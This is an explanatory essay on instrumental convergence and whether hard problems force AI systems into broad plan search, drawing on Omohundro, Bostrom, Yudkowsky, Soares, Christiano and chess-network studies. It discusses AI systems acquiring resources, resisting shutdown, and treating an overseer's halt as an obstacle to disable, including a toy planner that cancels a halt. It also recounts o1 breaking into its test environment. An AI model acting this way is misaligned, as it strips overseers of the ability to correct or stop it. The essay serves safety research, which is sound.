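# Whether Solving Hard Problems Requires Open-Ended Plan Search That Discovers Instrumental Strategies

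## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

In research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, an instrumental strategy is a step, such as getting money, buying computing power or staying in operation, that helps with many different goals. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win a yacht race both benefit from having money and staying alive. Since the late 2000s, some researchers have argued that capable AI systems would arrive at the same steps for the same reason, whatever their makers built them to do. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence.

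Some researchers, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that competence itself makes an AI system dangerous. On this view, a system able to do difficult work that nobody has done before must search widely over possible plans, and such a search will find strategies such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Others argue that trained skill, a narrow subject, a restricted planner or a division of labour could make the same work possible without such a search.

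### What Omohundro and Bostrom argued

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the two standard statements of instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and used a chess robot as his example. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, explains why the robot will resist being switched off. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen. The robot will also acquire space, time, energy and matter because they help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in concern for whom it hurts. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that many intelligent agents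 are likely to pursue certain instrumental values, because these would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because an action can serve people's goals without their having a drive to do it, as filing a tax return does for most people. He also attached conditions to the thesis. An agent without an easy way to acquire resources may not find the effort worthwhile, and rivals of similar power may already hold all the available resources. But he did not think a modest goal was a safeguard. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources indefinitely to check and re-check its count, as long as checking had no downside and no other action had a greater expected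 benefit.

Omohundro and Bostrom both started from a system that already plans. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Omohundro argued that almost every sufficiently powerful system would end up with such an architecture, because systems able to rewrite themselves would remove their own inconsistencies. His argument did not depend on how hard the problem was. So the claim that solving hard problems requires broad planning needs premises that neither of them supplied.

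### Terms

A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a policy for choosing them, meant to bring about an outcome. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, uses a trip from New York to San Francisco as his standard example of planning. This section uses the same trip to explain most of its terms.

Suppose a woman in New York has a meeting in San Francisco on Friday. She looks up flights, works out when each would land and what it would cost, and keeps the two best. This is *plan search*, which means generating candidate plans, predicting their results and keeping those that score well. If she searches only one airline's website, her *plan space*, the set of plans her search can consider, contains only that airline's flights and leaves out the train.

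If she checks another two hundred connections on the same site, she adds *depth*, which is more computation spent on the same kinds of action. *Breadth* means considering more kinds of action, such as taking the train, getting a lift from a friend, or persuading everybody else to meet in New York. The last differs from a flight because it works by changing what other people do. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives a more extreme series of examples in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). It runs from a plain thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Plan search is *open-ended* when nobody has limited the search space in advance to one domain, one set of means or a short horizon.

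The *world model* is the part of a system that predicts what follows from an action. The traveller uses hers to predict that a forty-minute connection in Chicago in January is risky. A gap in the world model can make her miss a good plan just as surely as a narrow plan space can. If she has no idea that her colleagues would happily come to New York, she will see no point in calling to ask them. Her *horizon* is how far ahead she considers consequences when she chooses. She would join a frequent-flyer scheme if she considered the next five years of trips, but not if she considered only this one.

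A *learned heuristic* is a trained rule that maps situations to good actions without comparing plans when it is used. A driver who brakes at a red light is applying one. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house using only such rules ("if body is in hallway, move North"), with enough of them to cover every position it normally gets into. Carlsmith warns against drawing too sharp a line between heuristics and planning, since all complex thought consists of many simple steps, and a system built from if-then rules may still, as a whole, be doing something close to travel planning.

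### Four steps, each of which can fail alone

In these terms the claim comes to this:

1. Hard, novel problems need plan search.
2. That search must be open-ended.
3. Open-ended search finds instrumental strategies.
4. The system then adopts them.

The usual reason for thinking that hard problems need plan search is that planning works where trial and error does not. Carlsmith calls planning a powerful and general way of getting results in complex, novel settings that offer few chances to practise. Grace describes a machine that tidies a house without comparing plans, which shows how the inference from solving a problem to searching over plans could fail. But she does not expect such a machine to find new ways to tidy the house or to cope reliably in unfamiliar circumstances, so her example does not undermine the argument for problems that really are new. It is still unclear how much apparently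 new work is new to a system with enough training.

A system may also search intensively within a narrow domain. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as a planner on Carlsmith's definition because it uses a model of the game to choose moves, but that model covers only the game. Carlsmith reserves the term "strategic awareness" for planners whose models could answer questions such as what would happen if the system had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo's model cannot represent either question, and this does not weaken its play.

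A broad search is not guaranteed to find instrumental strategies, and those it finds may not be useful. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith points out that a system may know enough about the world to see the value of power and still run a search that omits the relevant options, including some it would have rated highly. A strategy can also be useless because it takes too long. If a coding task is due in ten minutes, breaking into extra computers might help in principle, but there may not be time to do it and then use them. Formal theorems on power address how often such strategies are useful across many goals.

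The philosopher David Thorstad focuses his criticism on the gap between finding a strategy and adopting it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would actually pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the point to survival. If staying in operation serves one of an agent's goals, it does not follow that it serves the whole set.

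This is a good objection to the chess robot example, because the robot has only one goal. When Omohundro returned to the example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he had the robot kill because nothing in its scoring counts against murder. The objection is weaker against AI systems in general, since it shows only that other values could restrain a system. Whether a particular trained system has such values, and whether they are strong enough, has to be observed. Carlsmith's essay breaks the question down using the example of an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. How useful the money would be is only one of five factors in her choice. The others are how good honest work looks to her, how she feels about what she would have to do to get the money, how likely she is to succeed, and how bad it would be to fail.

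A strategy can also go unused when a language model writes an excellent business plan on request but does not pursue any such plan itself. Carlsmith counts such a system as a planner only if it uses plans to select its own actions.

### A planner with six steps

A toy case shows how the steps depend on each other. A planner starts with one machine and has six steps. At each step it chooses either WORK, which adds one unit of progress per machine, or COPY, which doubles the number of machines but adds no progress. COPY followed by five WORKs gives 10 units, while six WORKs give 6. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible plans, few enough to check every one.

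Set the target at 6 units and 50 of the 64 plans reach it, among them the plan that never copies. Raise the target to 20 and only these are left (C for COPY, W for WORK):

| Plan | Progress |
|---|---|
| C C C C C W | 32 |
| C C C C W W | 32 |
| C C C W W W | 24 |
| C C C W C W | 24 |
| C C W C W W | 20 |
| C C W C C W | 20 |

All six plans that reach the hard target open with two copies, compared with 14 of the 50 that reach the easy target (28 per cent) and a quarter of all 64 plans. The planner has no built-in preference for machines, but every plan that doesn't start by acquiring them fails to reach the hard target. This is about the smallest possible example of the intuition behind the claim.

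Without COPY, the best plan gives 6 units, and the planner can't reach 20 however long it searches. This case worries people who want to make a planner safe by narrowing its plan space, because the restriction that removed the instrumental strategy also left the planner unable to do the job.

Suppose instead that skill makes each WORK step produce four units per machine. Six WORK steps then produce 24 units, so the planner can reach 20 without copying. If COPY is allowed again, 54 of the 64 plans succeed. The target is still 20, but it is no longer hard to reach, because difficulty here depends on how large the target is relative to what one WORK step produces. Anyone who thinks that trained skill can replace broad search is assuming that skill can make real problems easier in the same way.

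Whether a planner copies also depends on its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. A planner that looks one step ahead never copies, because COPY adds no units during its own step. Over two steps, copying and then working gives 2 units, the same as working twice. Over three, copying once and then working twice gives 4 units, while working three times gives 3.

An *overseer* is a person or system that can inspect, correct or stop an AI system. Suppose the overseer halts the machine and all its copies after step four. Progress then cannot exceed 8. Now suppose the planner has a third action, which cancels the halt and takes one step. This leaves five useful steps and raises the limit to 16. Every plan that reaches 12 must cancel the halt, even though the planner places no value on staying switched on. The earlier target of 6 can still be reached without cancelling the halt, using one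 COPY and three WORKs.

The example makes three important assumptions. First, the planner knows exactly what each action does. If its world model wrongly predicted that COPY leaves the number of machines unchanged, it would treat copying as a wasted step and choose six WORKs. Second, the target is set from outside. A planner told to make as much progress as possible would choose one of the two plans worth 32 units, which use four or five COPYs, even if its user would have been satisfied with 6. Third, copying doesn't subtract from progress. If each COPY subtracted four units, no plan would net 20, and if each subtracted seven, the best plan would be the one that never copies, which illustrates Bostrom's condition about costs. The example doesn't show whether curing a disease is more like reaching 6 or reaching 20, or how much a COPY would subtract in the real world.

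### Permitted resources and taken ones

COPY might stand for renting a second server with money budgeted for it, or for breaking into someone else's server. The number of machines and the number of successful plans are the same either way. Omohundro's 2013 essay groups such methods together, listing trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might get resources from others. Thorstad distinguishes between them. He seeks money in the sense that he hopes for his wages every month, but few people who do that go on to rob banks, let alone seek control of the world.

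Permitted resource use means using the budget, machines and hours that the people in charge have granted for the task. Taking a machine they did not grant is a different act, even if the system could have got the same machine by asking. The same distinction applies to a halt, where a system can either ask its overseer for two more steps or disable the switch. A search that scores plans only on progress ranks the permitted and unpermitted versions equally, and it ranks the unpermitted one higher if asking takes an extra step. To separate them, someone has to build the limit into the score or the plan space, or enforce it from outside. A system that uses more computing power on a harder problem may therefore be doing only what its operators intended, and we need to know what they allowed before counting it as a case of the feared behaviour.

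## The case that difficulty itself forces broad search

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued on Discord about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo thought people could plausibly build systems much better than humans at understanding the world and much worse at pursuing goals in it. Yudkowsky thought the two abilities had too much in common for that. He later asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, because he picks them to suit whatever the other person is stuck on. But together, his replies to Ngo make a case that the danger comes more from the difficulty of a task than from the design of the system that does it.

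### Danger in the work

Yudkowsky described search in unusually bare terms because he thought his usual names for it had confused people. An input a, such as a series of actions or a design, produces a result f(a) in the world, and a function s scores that result. Search means finding, by any method, an a that makes s(f(a)) high. The traveller with her list of flights does this by comparing candidates. A cat, on Yudkowsky's account, mostly doesn't compare options when it pounces. Each failure to catch a mouse adjusted parts of its brain, and those parts now work together to move its legs the right way. His use of "search" is therefore broader than plan search and includes some of what a learned heuristic does.

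Ngo asked whether writing a poem counts if the poet only thinks a few words ahead. Yudkowsky answered that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that the danger comes from the strength of the search, however it is done.

Yudkowsky's illustration was a broken time machine. It has no mind and weighs no options, but it emits whatever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips existing later. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips than anything else, the machine emits the output that brings them about. He called it "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers" that killing the programmers yields more paperclips. He got the idea from a story he never published, in which a time loop had to be consistent with itself. The loop killed the people who built the time machine, because they would have prevented the loop if they had lived.

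The six-step planner supports part of this argument. Every plan that reaches its hard target begins with two COPYs, so checking every plan, reusing one that worked before, and sampling at random until one works would all lead to that opening. Most plans that reach the easy target begin differently, so the method of choosing matters there. The danger comes entirely from the task only if nearly every successful plan contains the dangerous step. The time machine example doesn't show which real problems are like that, because a machine that always picks the plan with the most paperclips will pick an extreme plan even when the task is easy.

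Ngo then proposed a system that writes plans down for people to look at and never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having people retype its DNA sequences into an email instead of letting it send them straight to a laboratory. (He did allow that a planner built to care only about hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous.)

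Ngo next suggested limiting the system to a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could write a very safe program that does this by printing "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The program is safe because no hard thinking went into its output, but for the same reason the output doesn't help Ngo. A useful plan would have to be one that people could follow but had not managed to find. Whatever found it would have to understand many complicated things and steer accurately through them, and it would be very dangerous if it steered toward an outcome other than the one its makers hoped for.

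This argument is better than the time machine one because it assumes only that the ability to find good plans is also an ability to find harmful ones, not that every good plan is harmful.

Ngo agreed that no sharp line separates working on a problem from manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, but he asked whether training could get a system to spend 99 per cent of its time on the first and 1 per cent on the second. Yudkowsky said that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completes a thought about killing them. Neither had evidence about how small training could make that share.

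### Why a general method might come first

Ngo asked why strong general planners should be common among the many different systems that might score well in training. Yudkowsky answered that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that overlap and work together. He argued that many methods of searching through possible systems will find such patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem.

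Suppose a trick for one subproblem takes a month of training to learn, and a general method that works on all of them takes five months. Training would then produce the separate tricks first on a task with three subproblems, but the general method first on a task with thirty. These figures are invented, but the argument depends on figures like them. If tricks are quick enough to learn, a large collection of them can solve a fairly hard task. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has made a similar argument that trained systems will tend to contain general-purpose search, because a hard problem breaks into many different subgoals and the same search can work on each.

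Yudkowsky also gave a reason to doubt that rules could replace reasoning about a goal. People write books of regulations for bureaucrats because they don't trust them to reason honestly towards a goal. A rulebook that worked without anybody reasoning about the goal would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that", because each complication in the world would need its own entry. A goal combined with a search based on the actual situation is far shorter. Grace's house-tidying machine would have the same problem wherever its rules left a gap.

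The parts of such a system also have to work toward the same end. Yudkowsky's example was a trader who trades five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then swaps the oranges for four apples. Each deal might look reasonable alone, but the trader has lost an apple. Training that penalises losses like this makes the parts work together more consistently, even if none of them checks the whole system. On his view, a system can come to behave as if it had a single aim even if nobody gave it one.

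He concluded that systems become general whether or not anyone intends them to. A car's colour doesn't affect how it drives, so a system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Its makers might get it to refuse blue cars, but they can't train it to be very good at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones. He likewise said "Perhaps, but not by default" when he considered whether a system could be good only at designing nanomachines and not at manipulating people.

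The comparison assumes the point in dispute, though, because we know that paint doesn't affect steering but not how much designing a molecule has in common with deceiving a person. Ngo thought, for instance, that running a company takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods, and that a system could excel at science with little of these. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities share will tend to think them more separate than they are. Ngo replied that people who don't know the mechanisms will also lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any thinking being both sees and hears.

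His most concrete evidence was human evolution. Natural selection rewarded chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other people, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants, which selection had never rewarded. Ngo pointed to a difference between this process and the training of neural networks. Genes pass on very little knowledge, so each person has to relearn what their parents knew, and this favours general learning ability. Yudkowsky had already accepted this as a reason why humans generalise, and had said that a system trained without a similar bottleneck might be slower to spread from one skill to taking over the world. This makes the human case weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

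Yudkowsky also makes a weaker claim than people often attribute to him. When Ngo summarised his view as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to be able to" search in a general and flexible way, he objected: "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." An AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones could exist in principle, he argued, but the first red-car driver that training finds is liable to drive blue cars too. In a later written summary, he changed Ngo's statement that the search process "is so general" to say that it is so general by default, and replaced "it'll be very hard to" constrain it with "I don't currently see how to". He also said he would be wrong if huge numbers of shallow, memorised patterns added up to a system that could design nanomachines but never learned enough about the wider world to know about the people in it.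 He called this one of the more plausible miracles.

Yudkowsky treats the first two of the four steps as probable, not as laws. He says the first systems able to solve hard, novel problems will probably use open-ended search, not that such problems require it. Describing a safe design that could exist therefore doesn't refute him. A critic has to show that people would find the safe design first, or soon enough. But his position is also a prediction about how training generalises, which people can check. He and Ngo already disagreed about the evidence in 2021. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of 2020, was more general than the economist Robin Hanson had expected, and Yudkowsky counted this in his own favour. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 counted against Hanson but thought it also counted somewhat against Yudkowsky, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very goal-directed. Yudkowsky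 replied that GPT-3 had mostly memorised shallow patterns, and he suspected that larger models of the same kind would not be enough for human-level general intelligence.

### Long tasks and obstacles

By 2023 language models had improved a great deal but still did not seem to want anything, and some people asked when those who had predicted goal-driven agents would change their minds. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that AI systems were not yet good at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not behaving much as if they had desires.

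His reason is that unexpected events disrupt long plans. A supplier goes bankrupt, or an experiment gives a result that makes no sense. A system that switches to a new target whenever this happens will not reach the old one. The systems that finish long tasks will be those that notice the obstacle, work out what it is, get past it and return to the target. Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Such wanting comes in degrees, and a chess program has a little of it because it reaches checkmate whatever its opponent does.

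Soares had argued in an earlier comment that we can't avoid this by having a system write out the whole plan at the start and then switching it off, because such plans are too big to write. A plan for a biology project would have to state what to do after every possible result. With twenty experiments and only two possible results each, it would need more than a million branches (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). For many of those branches, somebody would have to work out in advance what a surprising result would mean. Including something that can reason about the actual results would take far less work.

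Soares then claims, with what he says is even less argument, that although an AI may need to pursue some target to do well, that target need not be the one its makers trained it on. Pursuing things like good food and the admiration of friends once led humans to have many descendants. When humans invented birth control, it became clear that descendants had never been the target. If an AI's makers discover a similar mismatch and try to shut the AI down, they become one more obstacle to a system that excels at removing obstacles.

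Most of this is hard to disagree with as a description of what long tasks demand. The last step is doubtful because it treats an overseer's order to stop as the same kind of obstacle as a bankrupt supplier. An engineer can tell the two apart, and she can be very good at getting round supply problems without ever trying to get round her manager. A system might learn the same distinction if its training included enough orders to stop. The shutdown step therefore does not follow from skill at long tasks alone, and the case for it rests largely on Soares's doubt that training would give a system the targets its makers intend.

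In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a general audience and explained how training would produce the wanting. Developers reward an AI for succeeding at difficult tasks, and persistence helps it succeed, so training strengthens whatever makes it persist. Their example was a 2024 security test in which OpenAI gave its o1 model the task of retrieving a secret file from a server that, by mistake, had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started the server, and made it output the file. This is good evidence that a system trained on hard problems will work around an obstacle nobody planned. But o1 was still doing the task its testers had set, and nobody was trying to stop it, so the example adds no support for the doubtful step in the argument.

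### An adviser that wants nothing

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares with a thought experiment about a system that is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" The system can handle a long task because somebody can ask it again each time something goes wrong, so nobody has to write down the million branches. Asking it about Y tests whether it wants X. If it gives equally good advice about Y, it never wanted X and was just good at working out which actions have which consequences.

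If such a system is connected to machinery that carries out its answers, it will get past obstacles, so it "wants" things by Soares's definition. But whoever types the question decides what it wants. Christiano pointed out that arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, and he accused Soares of getting most of his argument's force by switching between the two meanings of "want". Christiano did think that a system that earns high reward across very varied situations is quite likely to end up wanting reward, or something that reliably goes with it. But he rejected the special link between wanting and long tasks, and asked for an example of a task that AI systems would be unable to do before they started to want things.

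The usual answer to Christiano appeals to the *scaffold*, an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and carries it out. The model alone may have no goal, but the model and scaffold together pursue one despite obstacles. As tasks get harder, people also have more reason to let the combined system handle obstacles on its own. The commenter who made this argument was trying to state Soares's side fairly and personally thought that strong forces worked against the outcome. Others who defended Soares said that a want people can read and change is still a want, and that whether future wants will stay readable is a separate question.

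Of the four steps, Christiano has a good objection to the fourth but none to the third. If a system's aim is a sentence in its prompt, people can read and rewrite it, and the system has no aim of its own to protect from them. But if a scaffold prompts for the action that would maximise X, it will get that action. If the action includes disabling the off switch, an adviser with no wants will still recommend it, just as the time machine would. Christiano's reply is therefore reassuring about hidden aims but much less so about badly chosen questions. It also depends on the aim staying in the prompt. One participant on his side conceded that this might stop being true if most of a system's power came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning much more heavily.

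Nobody in the exchange found a test that would settle the disagreement. One critic predicted, with 70 per cent confidence, that by December 2025 AI would be able to write novels as good as those in a typical American bookshop, and thought that systems as tool-like as GPT-4 could probably do it. A defender of Soares replied that almost the whole disagreement was over how to define "tool-like", and that defining it properly would take new science.

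### A text predictor that writes its own scaffold

People build the scaffold in that exchange, but in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagined a model that writes its own. The model only predicts text. It has better intuition than any human who ever lived, but it has no wants, no memory between runs, and room for only about ten seconds' worth of coherent human thought at a time. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a few lines of code that prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run the programs.

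The user reads the code and decides not to run it, but Veedrac also describes what might have happened if they had. One of the many calls to the model returns code to improve the effort's poor coordination. Later calls build on this, programs spread across the local computers, and the best-organised group eventually shuts the others down. The model never had any of this as a goal. Training had made it good at giving answers that work, and an agent is a very effective way to get a lot of paperclips.

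Veedrac contrasts this with Yudkowsky's view, where search is central. In the essay, search happens during training and again when the code runs, but the model need not search when it answers. If that is possible, a learned heuristic could start an open-ended search without performing one. Removing plan search from a model would then not be enough to make it safe, and someone would also have to control what people do with its output.

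One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* read Yudkowsky as saying that optimality and agency are the same thing, because agency is just coherent optimisation. On that view, a model as good as the one in the story would already be an agent. Veedrac replied that many things are optimal without optimising anything, such as the best-fit line on a chart. That is true, but a best-fit line doesn't propose a program because of what the program would do. Veedrac concedes in the essay that the model had some idea of the program's results when it chose to write it, so the model is closer to a planner than its description suggests.

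The story also has an earlier gap, because it requires a model trained to predict human writing to produce a much better answer than people write. Veedrac admits that nothing in training selected for answers that good, and treats them as a by-product of general skill. A reader who doubts that general skill would produce them can accept everything that follows and still not worry about text predictors. The story's opening did soon become ordinary, as programmers began putting real language models into roughly this kind of loop in 2023.

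### Byrnes's three ways out

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later reviewed Soares's essay and accepted its central point. Language models don't try hard to accomplish long-term goals on their own, which may please someone worried about AI but will disappoint an investor who hopes for an AI that can run a company as well as Jeff Bezos. People are working to change this. But Byrnes voted against including the essay in a collection of the year's best posts, partly because Soares had not mentioned the real reasons for hope, of which Byrnes named three.

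Like a person, an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity and be helpful, and the second desire could be strong enough to outweigh the first when they conflict. This is close to Thorstad's point that an agent's other values can restrain it, and it is the most direct reply to the claim that an overseer is just another obstacle. Developers would still have to make the second desire strong enough and ensure it stays that strong in situations that training did not cover.

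Byrnes next suggests designing the AI's desire so that it never makes turning against people appealing, even in unfamiliar situations. He gives the example of process-based supervision, in which people judge the AI's steps rather than the final result. He thinks the idea is sound in principle but is sceptical about putting it into practice.

People could also decline to build AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and keep humans in the loop. This approach doesn't depend on the AI's values, but it gives up some of the work that made such systems attractive, and Byrnes acknowledges the economic pressure to build them anyway. Christiano's adviser keeps a human in the loop because somebody has to consult it again after every setback, but that ends if its owner writes a scaffold to do the consulting.

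## The case that learned skill can replace search

Practice often replaces planning. A taxi driver with twenty years' experience can choose a route without comparing options on a map, as a new driver would. Some researchers expect training to do the same for AI systems, storing good decisions in advance so that a system could do difficult work with little or no search while it acts.

### How agentic must the first system be?

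Ngo argues that systems pursue goals to different degrees, depending on how people trained them. He made this argument in January 2022, after Raemon (2022) considered, in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, what would happen if someone asked an AI for a plan to cure cancer. The worry was that most plans likely to work would involve acquiring resources.

Ngo asked readers to replace "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, so something else has to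 explain why curing cancer is more like conquering the galaxy than like playing chess.

One commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. The commenter admitted that nobody knows, but thought some tasks were clearly past that point, such as building a company that sells a real product against established competitors. A system that can outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

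Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that chess programs behave well only because their makers can describe the whole space of chess moves and confine the search to it. A person told to win at chess, he argued, would buy a copy of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Ngo agreed with almost all of this but thought Mowshowitz was answering a different question. Ngo wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be. He thought a highly agentic system would do undesirable things whatever task it got, so we learn very little about any particular task from its behaviour. He accepted that more agentic systems would do these tasks better, but denied that a system must be highly agentic to do them very well.

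Ngo's reason for hope was that a general intelligence can still be better at some tasks than others. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI might have the opposite strengths and do groundbreaking science long before it became good at seizing power. Another commenter objected that the order of human achievements may partly reflect what people cared about, since solving the Riemann hypothesis was never humanity's main goal. Ngo also expected his reasoning to stop being useful eventually, once systems were capable enough to take over easily even if that wasn't their strength.

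Ngo's question is more useful than asking what an arbitrarily powerful planner would do, because its answer can vary by task and people can check it as systems improve. But it doesn't explain how a system could do hard work without pursuing goals very much.

### Doing the optimisation in advance

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, offers part of an explanation by distinguishing direct from amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out its answer afresh in each situation, for example by comparing possible moves. An amortised optimiser has learned from many examples how to go straight from a situation to a good answer. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the computation for the search happens during training, and every later use benefits from it.

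A direct optimiser usually finds better answers when it has longer to search, whereas an amortised one gives much the same answer regardless of the time available and improves mainly through more or better training. Millidge classed language models as mostly amortised.

Engineers can also combine learned skill with search. *INTACT* (2026) describes a control system that builds on a planner that samples actions at random and ranks them with a learned world model. The new system learns to turn the difference between the current situation and the goal directly into a plan, which it can carry out immediately or check with a small local search.

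Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, apply a similar idea to the motivations of trained systems. In their account, known as shard theory, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it in the situation where it arrived. A child who enjoys juice learns to reach for the juice in front of her long before she has a general goal of getting juice. Training an AI would likewise produce many heuristics, each active only in some contexts. Turner and Pope accept that such a system can plan, since its heuristics can suggest and reject plans, but they deny that it must search for the plan that scores highest on a single measure.

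They also give a reason for a sensible agent to avoid doing so. Every way of scoring plans has errors, and a thorough search for the highest score tends to find plans that score well because of those errors. For example, someone who wants her friend to be happy doesn't search every possible plan for the one that would most convince her that he is happy, because that plan might well involve deceiving her.

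This answers Yudkowsky's example of the paperclip time machine well, but less clearly answers his example of the trader who loses an apple. Training that penalises such losses would push context-bound heuristics towards a common aim, and Turner and Pope's account doesn't show how far.

### Chess without search

Chess is a good test of how much search a model can absorb in training, because strong chess programs had always relied on looking ahead. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues downloaded 10 million human games from the website Lichess. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 search each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds and estimate the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates covering about 530 million positions, and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

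The Google DeepMind researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It compares moves, but the researchers gave it no procedure for working through the opponent's replies. They also trained a version that goes straight from the position to a move, as a learned heuristic does. In a smaller experiment, this version solved 66 per cent of puzzles, compared with 83 per cent for the one that scores moves. They attributed most of the gap to this version having learned from fewer examples.

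The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have solved that many by remembering them.

Against other programs, though, its rating was only 2299. The Stockfish setting that had labelled its data reached 2713 against programs and solved 99.8 per cent of the puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the network did so much better against people: people often resign when they are losing, ratings may not be comparable because people and programs rarely play each other, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The ratings against programs are the fairer measure of how well stored skill replaced search, and they show a large gap of 414 points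 between the network and Stockfish.

The network also struggled to finish games it was winning. When several moves all had a predicted chance of winning close to 100 per cent, it could switch from one winning approach to another without completing either. This is a small case of what Soares says about long tasks, since each move was good but nothing made the network stick to one approach. To address this, the team consulted Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent. The player that earned these ratings therefore used some search, but only in positions where it was already far ahead.

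Search also produced everything the network learned from. Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source. Stockfish considers only chess moves, so the network learned to choose only among chess moves. Replacing search with learned skill is safer only if the decisions being learned are safe. If the teacher had instead searched over actions in the real world and found that seizing computers worked, a student trained on its choices could learn to seize computers without searching.

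### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

A network without a programmed search procedure may still have learned one. Ruoss and colleagues found a hint of this when they varied the number of layers in small networks of equal total size. Networks with 8 or more layers solved about 80 per cent of puzzles, compared with 55 per cent or fewer for those with 2 or 4. The researchers noted that extra layers could let a network work through more steps.

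Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such steps in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with search, but they studied only the network, which chooses a move after a single pass over the board. They gave it about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a smaller version could not.

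In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela plays the knight move because of the rook move that follows, its choice should depend on what it has computed about h4. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that greatly altered Leela's choice but had little effect on a weaker network. They recorded Leela's internal values for one square on the changed board and copied them into a run on the original board. If Leela then gave the right move a lower probability, it must have been using the information at that square.

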